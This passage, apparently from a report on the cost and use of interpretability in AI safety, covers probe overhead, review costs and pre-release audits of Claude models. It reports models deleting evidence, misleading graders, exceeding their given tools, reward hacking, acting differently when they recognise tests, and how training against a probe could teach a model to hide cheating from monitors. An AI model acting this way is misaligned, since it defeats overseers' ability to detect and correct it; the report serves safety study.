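where m is the number of activations the probes read in that step, t_c is the time to copy one of them out of the model, and t_p is the time to score it. Khatri measured this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop without a graphics chip. A probe with a small neural network took about 160 microseconds per activation. Eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. The effect on total speed was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

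Those figures are of little use for estimating the delay in a busy service. With 50 users in a batch, the same eight probes would read 400 activations per step, and scoring them one after another would take 64 milliseconds, longer than the step itself. A large service would have to score the whole batch at once on the chip that runs the model. Undercurrent can't do this yet, and Khatri makes no claims about its overhead on graphics chips.

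An operator can cap how long a reply waits for a probe, for example at 250 milliseconds, and choose whether the reply continues or stops when the time runs out. A safety filter would normally stop the reply. But in vLLM the whole batch of requests waits, so a slow probe on one person's request delays other people's replies.

An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and scores them while the model keeps writing. It can't stop the reply, but it is good enough for a shadow deployment or for finding accounts that deserve a closer look, and it should add almost no delay as long as it keeps up. Khatri tested a probe that couldn't keep up because it took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as a step. When the queue could discard activations, replies came at normal speed but the probe scored only about half of the text. When the queue had to keep them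 all, the model produced 53% fewer tokens per second.

### The cost of capturing activations

The best public measurement of activation capture alone is in Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which evaluates probes that monitor AI agents. Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, used the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With one request in the batch, a pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds, and reading one layer added no measurable delay. With eight requests, it added 0.067%. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text.

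These numbers don't include the time to run the probe, the cost of human review or the harm from wrongly blocked actions. The model is also small, and a commercial service may run much larger batches. A probe that reads every layer, as Anthropic's does, could use too much memory if the service stored every layer's activations. A linear probe doesn't need them all at once because its score is a sum, w·x = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L, with one term per layer. The service can add each term as that layer runs and then discard the activation.

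### Running a thousand probes at once

A lab may want separate probes for many kinds of misuse, or for the policies of different customers. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes at once on Gemma-2-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter Google model, using one A100 chip. When the probes read one layer at the final token, every type they tried reduced throughput only slightly. When the probes read all 42 layers at every token, those built from small neural networks or SAEs cut throughput to 66–81% of normal.

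Such probes also need memory for their weights and for the information they store about each conversation so far. This leaves less memory for the KV cache, where the engine stores the results it has computed for earlier tokens. With the neural-network and SAE probes, the cache had only 68% to 72% of its usual capacity, so the chip could hold fewer conversations at a time.

Spanioli and David's GateWatch replaces the weighted sum with a short logical rule. It turns SAE features into yes-or-no facts, such as whether a feature has been active anywhere in the text or at the last token. In their example, a spam rule uses one feature for offers and another for personal forms of address. It flags text that contains an offer and doesn't end with a form of address. This catches "Get your free prize" but passes "Thanks, John", which ends with a name.

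A rule needs 3.8 features on average. Computing them takes about 14,000 multiplications per token, compared with 59 million for all 16,384 features of an SAE at one layer. Probes that use the same feature share its computation, and most of the facts take one bit of memory per conversation. With 1,000 GateWatch probes, the model kept 97% to 98% of its throughput and at least 99.8% of its cache capacity.

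GateWatch sacrifices some accuracy. Over 24 classification tasks, it averaged 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for a probe using the full SAE and 83.8% for the best ordinary activation probe. Even this comparison favours GateWatch, because its rules could use every layer and token while the other probes saw only one layer at the last token. With the same access, GateWatch scored 7.6 points below the SAE probe. It did well when the answer depended on which concepts appeared in a text, as with spam, and badly when it depended on how those concepts related. This suggests it would struggle to tell attackers from defenders in cybersecurity.

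None of the 24 tasks involved monitoring an AI agent for unsafe behaviour, and the test with 1,000 probes included artificial ones used only to measure computing overhead. In that test, plain linear probes kept 95% to 96% of throughput when the system processed each layer as it ran. A lab that doesn't need readable rules could therefore keep its ordinary probes and get most of the saving from better serving code.

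### When people review the flags

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges at one cent each, or $10,000 in total, and a probe adds 1%, or $100. If a person who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each flagged exchange, each flag costs $5. These prices are invented. The table shows how the review bill depends on the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the monitor marks as harmful.

| Flag rate | Flags | Hours of review | Staff cost | Staff cost ÷ probe's compute cost |
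|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 20 | 1.7 | $100 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 42 | $2,500 | 25 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 833 | $50,000 | 500 |

Having staff review flagged exchanges costs more than the probe's compute once the probe flags more than 20 exchanges in a million. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system would have refused, review costs 25 times as much as the probe's compute. That rate produces 500 flags per million exchanges, so if 10 of the million are harmful, at least 490 of the flags are false alarms. At a flag rate of 1%, review costs five times as much as serving the model.

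Even with cheaper review, checking flags would cost more than running the probe. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) assumes 42 cents per false alarm for a system that drafts customer-service replies. At that price, reviewing 500 flags would cost $210, twice as much as the probe's compute. Compute matters more with heavier monitoring, such as the checks OpenAI introduced in August, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). At 20% overhead, monitoring the million exchanges would cost $2,000, nearly as much as reviewing 500 flags at the earlier, higher price.

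A lab can avoid most human review by having a language model check the flags first. Checking 10,000 flags at one cent each costs $100. If the model clears 95% of them, people review the remaining 500, and the total cost falls from $50,000 to $2,600. Automatic blocking removes routine review altogether, but some users then have their requests wrongly refused.

A monitor may check a long agent task many times, which makes a false alarm during the task more likely. Gao gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per check. The formula gives 40% for ten checks at p = 5%, and 4.9% for 100 checks at p = 0.05%. False alarms on the same task tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably lower, but a rate measured on single exchanges may still badly understate how often a monitor interrupts an agent.

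In October 2026, Goodfire claimed that its monitors on Kimi K3 cut the cost of checking a million exchanges from about $200,000 with an external monitor to about $185. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The monitors are probes meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which presents Goodfire's research behind the probes, the external alternative is a second language model that judges outputs, which Goodfire calls "slow and prohibitively expensive".

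Goodfire sells the cheaper option, and the size of the saving depends heavily on the comparison. At $200,000 per million exchanges, the external monitor costs 20 cents per exchange, which is plausible for a large model reading long agent transcripts but far too much for a small text classifier. A lab that kept the monitor as a second stage would also save less. If the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the monitor, as Anthropic's did, the total would be $185 + 0.055 × $200,000, or about $11,200, which is still a 94% saving. Human review would add to this, since at $5 per flagged exchange, $185 covers only 37 reviews.

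### New models and new traffic

A probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it was trained on. A new model may represent the same concept in a different direction, or have activation vectors of a different length, and either change can make the old weights useless. A text classifier can often be reused because it takes text as input. A lab that replaces a text classifier with a probe therefore saves compute every day but has to retrain the probe for every new model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 within three months of Fable 5, so a lab can face this retraining several times a year.

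Retraining a probe for a new model is cheap if the lab has kept its labelled examples. Anthropic used about 70,000 examples in its 2025 study. Running that many through a new model would cost $700 at one cent each, and fitting a linear probe to the resulting activations takes little compute. Testing the probe against attacks costs much more. At $60 an hour, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming on Anthropic's probe system would come to about $104,000, before bounties. A text classifier needs attack tests too, so only part of this cost comes from using interpretability.

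The lab also has to set a new threshold. One simple method is to run n harmless examples through the probe and put the threshold at the highest score. The chance that this threshold has a true false-alarm rate above α is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that chance below δ, the lab needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, Gao's formula requires 59 examples for a false-alarm limit of 5%, and 5,990 for a limit of 0.05%. The examples must be independent and come from the kind of traffic the probe will see. A popular chatbot produces that many in minutes, but a new agent product may not have enough at launch. One of Gao's four evaluations had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

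Having enough examples doesn't help if the traffic then changes. Gao also tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attacks hide text in a tool's output to hijack an agent. Each case contained ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Those rates come from only 14 and 15 false alarms in 75 cases, but Gao calculates that chance alone would produce 14 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

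A probe can fail this way even when its average performance is good. Another probe in the same test ranked a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one 92% of the time, but with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack.

Users complain when false alarms rise, but missed attacks can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody labels the traffic that a monitor lets through. A lab therefore has to keep sending test attacks through the live system, especially after a change such as allowing longer prompts or file uploads. It also needs to check that an alarm still indicates the same thing about the model. When Munigety rephrased the prompts in a simple name-completion task for GPT-2, SAE features often kept responding to the same names but had much less effect on the model's answer.

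Upgrading the serving engine can break a probe even if the model and the traffic stay the same. Undercurrent reads parts of vLLM that vLLM's developers don't document, so Khatri limits it to version 0.28. Spanioli and David ran GateWatch on version 0.30, which Undercurrent doesn't support. An operator whose probe software doesn't support a new version has to update the software and repeat its tests before upgrading, or delay the upgrade and any speed improvements it brings.

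## Interpretability during training and before release

Most of the obstacles in a running service disappear when a lab studies a model before release. No customer is waiting for a reply, so researchers can store transcripts, read the activations hours or days later, and choose how much to read. An NLA that describes every token of a 10,000-token transcript generates about 5 million tokens, which would cost $200 at $40 per million, the output price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for reading a transcript in full at around 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts in production audits are longer. Reading 50 sampled tokens per transcript would cost $1, so a lab could check 1,000 transcripts for about $1,000, once per model.

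### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical. In one, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a log. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action, such as deleting the files, in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so the result might only show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

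Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers investigated this. They first compared the final model with a snapshot from earlier in its training to find SAE features that had become more active on tests of this kind. Four of these features were labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

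A second comparison used only the models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. The researchers sampled replies from

logits_amplified = logits_new + α × (logits_new − logits_old)

With α = 1, this method doubles every difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4.5 gave a word a score of 3 and Sonnet 4 gave it 2, the amplified score would be 4. The amplified model mentioned testing earlier and more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it at all. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so.

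The researchers then used steering to suppress these representations. They collected 14 vectors: ten SAE features and four differences between contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They reran the tests while steering against one vector at a time, at every token.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered (highest) | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
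|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often, but only some of the suppressions led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1% to 5%. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features with the same strength and got no misaligned actions, so the misaligned actions were probably not just caused by steering damaging the model.

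That control doesn't rule out every other explanation. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent. In one case the steered model deleted files without any of the reasoning that normally comes before a misaligned action, and Anthropic accepted that the steering might have impaired its reasoning. A vector for "this is a test" might also contain some of the model's representation of ethical behaviour. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it is probably a slight overestimate of that vector's effect.

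Anthropic was reassured that even the steered model did no worse than Sonnet 4. On the first test, 9 and 11 cases out of 100 are too close to tell apart. The research-sabotage test is better evidence of improvement, since a few percent is far below 40%. The researchers also steered the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of misaligned actions rose more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's. So later training probably improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

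In longer simulated conversations, suppressing some vectors made the model follow harmful instructions more often, but the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. The features also only weakly predicted which unsteered replies from the earlier snapshot would be misaligned, so test recognition explains only a small part of the variation between runs.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It still judged the model very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, and released it. The audit had replaced a zero that nobody could interpret with a rough estimate of how much worse the model might behave if it didn't recognise a test. The estimate was reassuring, so it supported a decision that Anthropic might well have made anyway. It is unclear how high the estimate would have had to be to stop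 the release.

The work affected how Anthropic tests models. It recommended more realistic scenarios and making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the alignment assessment took up 65 pages of the system card and that its white-box part alone, at 26 pages, was longer than any of the card's other sections.

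### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers already had an idea of what to look for. NLAs are more useful when nobody knows why a model did something odd, because they describe an activation without researchers having to ask a specific question first.

The verbalizer, the half of an NLA that writes the text, is a full copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation h replacing the numbers that would normally represent one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes its description z one token at a time. The other half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the same model that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

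At first, neither copy can do its job. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on examples. They cut off passages of ordinary text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would need to keep track of at each point. The verbalizer learned to write that list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this training, the two copies together recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

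Reinforcement learning does the rest. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and each one earns the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that score better than the rest of the group more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns by ordinary regression to predict h from the latest descriptions. The researchers measure progress as

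FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE (fraction of variance explained) of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor guessed the average every time.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the initial training on examples, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To check for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished NLAs' descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

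Training an NLA takes much more computation than fitting a probe. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the initial training on examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models, though Anthropic has done the training at least twice. An NLA also works on related versions of its model, so Anthropic usually starts from an early snapshot, and the training need not delay a release.

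### What the Claude Opus 4.6 audit found

The most useful finding concerned early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. In five transcripts where the model switched languages, the NLA text repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

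This pattern suggested a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint hints. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. This is an unusually strong check on the NLA because the examples can be confirmed without relying on it.

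In a second case, which raised the possibility of deception, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. According to the NLA text, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

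They checked this with an attribution graph, a method that estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 492. This confirms that the model had calculated the answer in advance. It is weaker evidence about intent, and the case for intent still depends on where the word "deception" appeared in text from a tool known to make things up.

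NLAs also detected evaluation awareness that the model had not expressed. On 16 sets of tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as test-aware if the NLA text for any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test. On ten of the 16 sets, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware. The model never mentioned testing in its replies on seven of those ten.

The researchers could not directly check what a model believed, so they tested whether the measure moved in the right direction. When they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness on six sets of tests, the measure rose or fell as expected on all six. When they rewrote eleven sets of prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same.

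The exact percentages are much less informative. In real coding sessions, the NLA measure flagged two of 50 transcripts, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the true background rate could be above 10%, so a test set that scores just over 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Sampling can also cause the measure to miss evaluation awareness. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the measure found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because the 50 sampled tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

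The researchers also studied when NLAs make false statements, using claims about the input text because anyone can check those. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. More training did not make false claims less common. Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, it could also infer something plausible that the activation never contained, which a linear probe is too simple to do.

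### NLAs on an auditing benchmark

To test whether NLAs help an investigator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained it on fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed errors in reward models (the models that score replies during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes.

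An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list strange habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the motive | No reliable gain |
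| All of it | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Only the part with the fake documents | No gain over searching | No reliable gain |

The first row matters most to an outside auditor, who rarely has the training data. A lab has that data, and the last row suggests that text search works very well if investigators know roughly where to look. When agents had all the data, they tended to search the later training stages and overlook the fake documents. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits.

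The benchmark probably overstates somewhat how well NLAs work. The researchers trained theirs just before the middle layer, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, revealed particular habits but not the underlying motive. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

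### Have findings changed a release?

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain many more interpretability findings. During a pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA picked up reasoning about a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The NLA text described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work.

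Anthropic also investigated why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while steering it towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that the positive states lead the model to act immediately, while the others make it deliberate first.

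Neither finding determined whether the model was released. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* explains that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could have given attackers a huge supply of new ways to break into software. Capability tests can establish that risk without access to activations.

Interpretability was part of one formal review before internal use. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card, Anthropic ran about a dozen assessments during a 24-hour window before staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools. The interpretability, alignment and security teams all took part. A bad result could presumably have delayed internal use. The assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light later.

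Researchers auditing Mythos Preview repeated the steering experiment from Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, another outside summary, puts the white-box rate of evaluation awareness at about 29%. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse but still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes still took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness of crossing a line. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the same system card, the model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where cheating the grader was a particular risk, and actively tried to exploit the grading in 6%. This affected how the model presented its work, but not the code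 itself.

By November, measuring hidden evaluation awareness had become a regular part of the audit. The pipeline gives a transcript 6 or more out of 10 only if the readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The older Sonnet 4.5 audit was more informative on this point because its researchers suppressed the awareness and measured the difference in behaviour.

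| Model | Interpretability finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 8–9% misaligned actions with test recognition suppressed | Anthropic released it and called for more realistic tests |
| Mythos Preview | Hidden reasoning about a grader; about 29% test awareness | Anthropic withheld it because of its hacking ability |
| Mythos 5 | Hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of the riskiest coding episodes | Anthropic released it in June |
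| Mythos 5.1 | Test awareness behind a choice in 35% of transcripts | Anthropic raised its risk rating because of security incidents |
| Mythos 5.2 | Test awareness behind a choice in 43% of transcripts | Anthropic released it and kept the same risk rating |

None of these findings is known to have delayed or stopped a release. The risk rating changed only once, from "very low" to "low" with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 despite the rise in evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating but wrote that such assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes".

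The structure of Anthropic's safety argument makes it hard for a single interpretability measurement to change the outcome. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that the risk from misalignment is low. The alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work, supports only part of the third claim. Other claims rest on experience with earlier models and on safeguards that would limit the damage if a model misbehaved. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. A higher measurement of evaluation awareness can therefore reduce confidence in one part of the argument without crossing any set limit.

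An audit with a reassuring result can be valuable even if it changes nothing, because the lab did not know the result beforehand. But this benefit is hard to demonstrate in terms of the adoption inequality. A problem found just before launch also has few cheap remedies, because the lab has already spent most of its budget on the model.

### Finding problems while training continues

During training, a lab can fix the data or the task and continue training. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, using SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline found the features by comparing texts that contained a concept with similar texts without it.

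The flagging rule picked out transcripts in the top 1% for a feature, which produces many uninteresting results. If a lab tracked 50 features and each independently flagged a random 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of transcripts would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Many would be harmless, such as those where the model was reading about deception or writing a story about it. Claude filtered out groups like these, and staff then read the most worrying transcripts.

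In one transcript, the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to score it, and a "strategic manipulation" feature became active. In another, the model could not finish a task in a web browser, so it used the application finder to run commands outside the tools it had been given. A third transcript resulted from a mistake by Anthropic. The task involved deleting files, but the model had no tool for that, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones.

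Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had found. This is better evidence of usefulness than the audits provide, because the readings changed how the lab trained a frontier model. Anthropic had not used the method on this scale before. The June figures on hidden awareness of grading also come from training episodes, which suggests that Anthropic kept using the method.

The public evidence for probes in this role comes from outside the frontier labs. In September 2026, Goodfire published probes for reward hacking in three open Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Its researchers wrote simple examples of code with and without cheating and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then looked for internet text that strongly activated this direction. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests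 instead of in normal use, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither is much like the coding examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure in general.

On three benchmarks of agentic tasks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It uses the term broadly, to include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently, so not all of these cases would alarm a lab. The probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and they worked on tasks quite unlike the synthetic examples.

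Cheating rates this high also make detection look easier than it would be in a better-designed training run. A hypothetical probe might catch 90% of cheating and wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts. If 70% of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, the probe flags 630 cheating attempts and 15 honest ones, so 98% of its flags are correct. If only 1% involve cheating, it flags 9 cheating attempts and about 50 honest ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct.

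Goodfire proposes that a lab could pause a training run when the probe detects cheating, or use the probe to find and repair impossible tasks and broken test environments. Goodfire was still researching whether these measures would reduce reward hacking. The published results show that the probes can detect reward hacking in finished open models, but not whether they improve a training run.

In a separate project, Goodfire searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for the source of unwanted behaviour. Ai2, the research institute behind Olmo 3, publishes the model's data, intermediate versions and training recipes. The project focused on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Ai2 wrote in September 2026 that this stage made Olmo more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions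 framed as fiction.

Goodfire developed a method to predict, before a full training run, which behaviours a set of preference pairs would strengthen. Its researchers traced some of the unsafe behaviour to pairs in which the preferred response helped with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. They then changed the data and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains. With the same method, they also found that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which people would probably not have thought to test for.

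Leon Bergen of Goodfire said the open pipeline meant the team "didn't have to guess" which stage had caused an effect. A frontier lab has the same access to its own models, so it could do this work without publishing anything. Anthropic's discovery of the mistranslated training examples was similar, but its researchers started from a strange behaviour and worked back to the data. Goodfire's method starts from the data, so a lab could use it to remove bad examples before paying for the training run. No frontier lab is publicly known to use the method routinely.

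### Could a model learn to hide from the probe?

If a probe can detect cheating, it is tempting to add its score to the reward, so that training maximises something like R − λ(w·x + b), where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can then earn more by cheating less. It can also keep cheating and change its activations so that the probe no longer responds. Replacing x with

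x′ = x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w

removes everything the probe measures and leaves the rest of the activation untouched. If x has 5,000 entries, the probe reads one direction and the other 4,999 remain available to represent the same plan. Training has no reason to prefer honesty over this kind of concealment, and concealment might be easier to learn.

A lab could have the same problem even without an explicit penalty. Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 episodes and the probe flags 900. If the lab discards those 900 and trains on the rest, every rewarded case of cheating is one that the probe missed. The model may then learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

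Repairing the task is much safer because it removes the reward for all 1,000 episodes, including the 100 that the probe missed. In Mythos Preview's training, for example, the model emptied files because it had no tool to delete them. If Anthropic had penalised the guilt feature, the model might have learned to empty the files without activating it. Providing a deletion tool would remove the reason for the workaround without training the model to suppress the feature. Anthropic states that it "never used feature activations as a direct training signal".

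This rule doesn't remove the pressure entirely. If staff keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, the resulting model may cheat in ways the features don't detect. The effect should be much weaker than that of a penalty, because choosing the run with the fewest alarms out of eight supplies only three bits of information about the probe (2³ = 8), while a penalty can adjust the model at every one of thousands of updates. A lab can also keep a second detector, built from different examples at another layer, and never use it to make training decisions. If the first detector's alarms fall and the second's don't, the model has probably become harder to monitor without becoming more honest.

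## Compute and staff compared with training budgets

A reserve detector of this kind takes little computation to run. Inventing probes, SAEs and NLAs cost far more, because a research team also pays for every idea that fails. If m models end up using a tool, its average cost per model is

I/m + T + n × u

where I is the cost of inventing the tool, T is the cost of fitting it to a new model, n is the number of uses per model, and u is the cost of each use. For NLAs, T was about $1,700 on Gemma-3-27B, not counting the initial training on examples, and u is about $1 for a Claude transcript with 50 sampled tokens.

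Only T and n × u belong in the adoption inequality, because a lab deciding whether to use a finished tool has already spent I and can't get it back. A high I can explain why a tool hasn't been built yet, but not why a lab doesn't use one that exists. A competitor can also skip most of I by reading the published paper.

### What Anthropic counts as safety research

In September 2026 Anthropic released figures on its own research, including how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It presented the figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report on the release, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

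Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of that 6% is interpretability. Some interpretability work may not be counted, because Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also left out the compute used to run its safety classifiers, so the figure excludes probes that screen customers' traffic. Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because of these exclusions.

How a lab counts mixed work could change its safety share a lot. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute on pure safety research, 10 on work that serves both safety and capabilities, and 84 on capabilities alone. Its safety share is 6% by Anthropic's rule, but 11% if half of the mixed work counts as safety.

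Compute is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Within the AI research that AI itself carries out, the safety share was about 12%, twice as high. A likely reason is that safety researchers use agents and small experiments heavily but rarely start a huge training run.

The 6% covers a single week, and Anthropic measured it itself. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should publish such figures regularly and have outside auditors verify them. The auditors would need to check that the company labels its compute use correctly and has no other chips doing undeclared work. Lifland wants this mainly so that governments can slow AI development, but the audits would also make it possible to compare how much compute labs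 use for safety.

### An upper bound in dollars

Anthropic's total spending is much better documented. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, puts compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese business report on a company filing, gives the precise figure as $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. That is more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the whole first half of the year.

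Converting the 6% into dollars also requires the share of this spending that went to research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) states that research and training took the majority of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The upper bound assumes that research and training took all of it and that all safety research was interpretability. The last column uses more realistic guesses for both.

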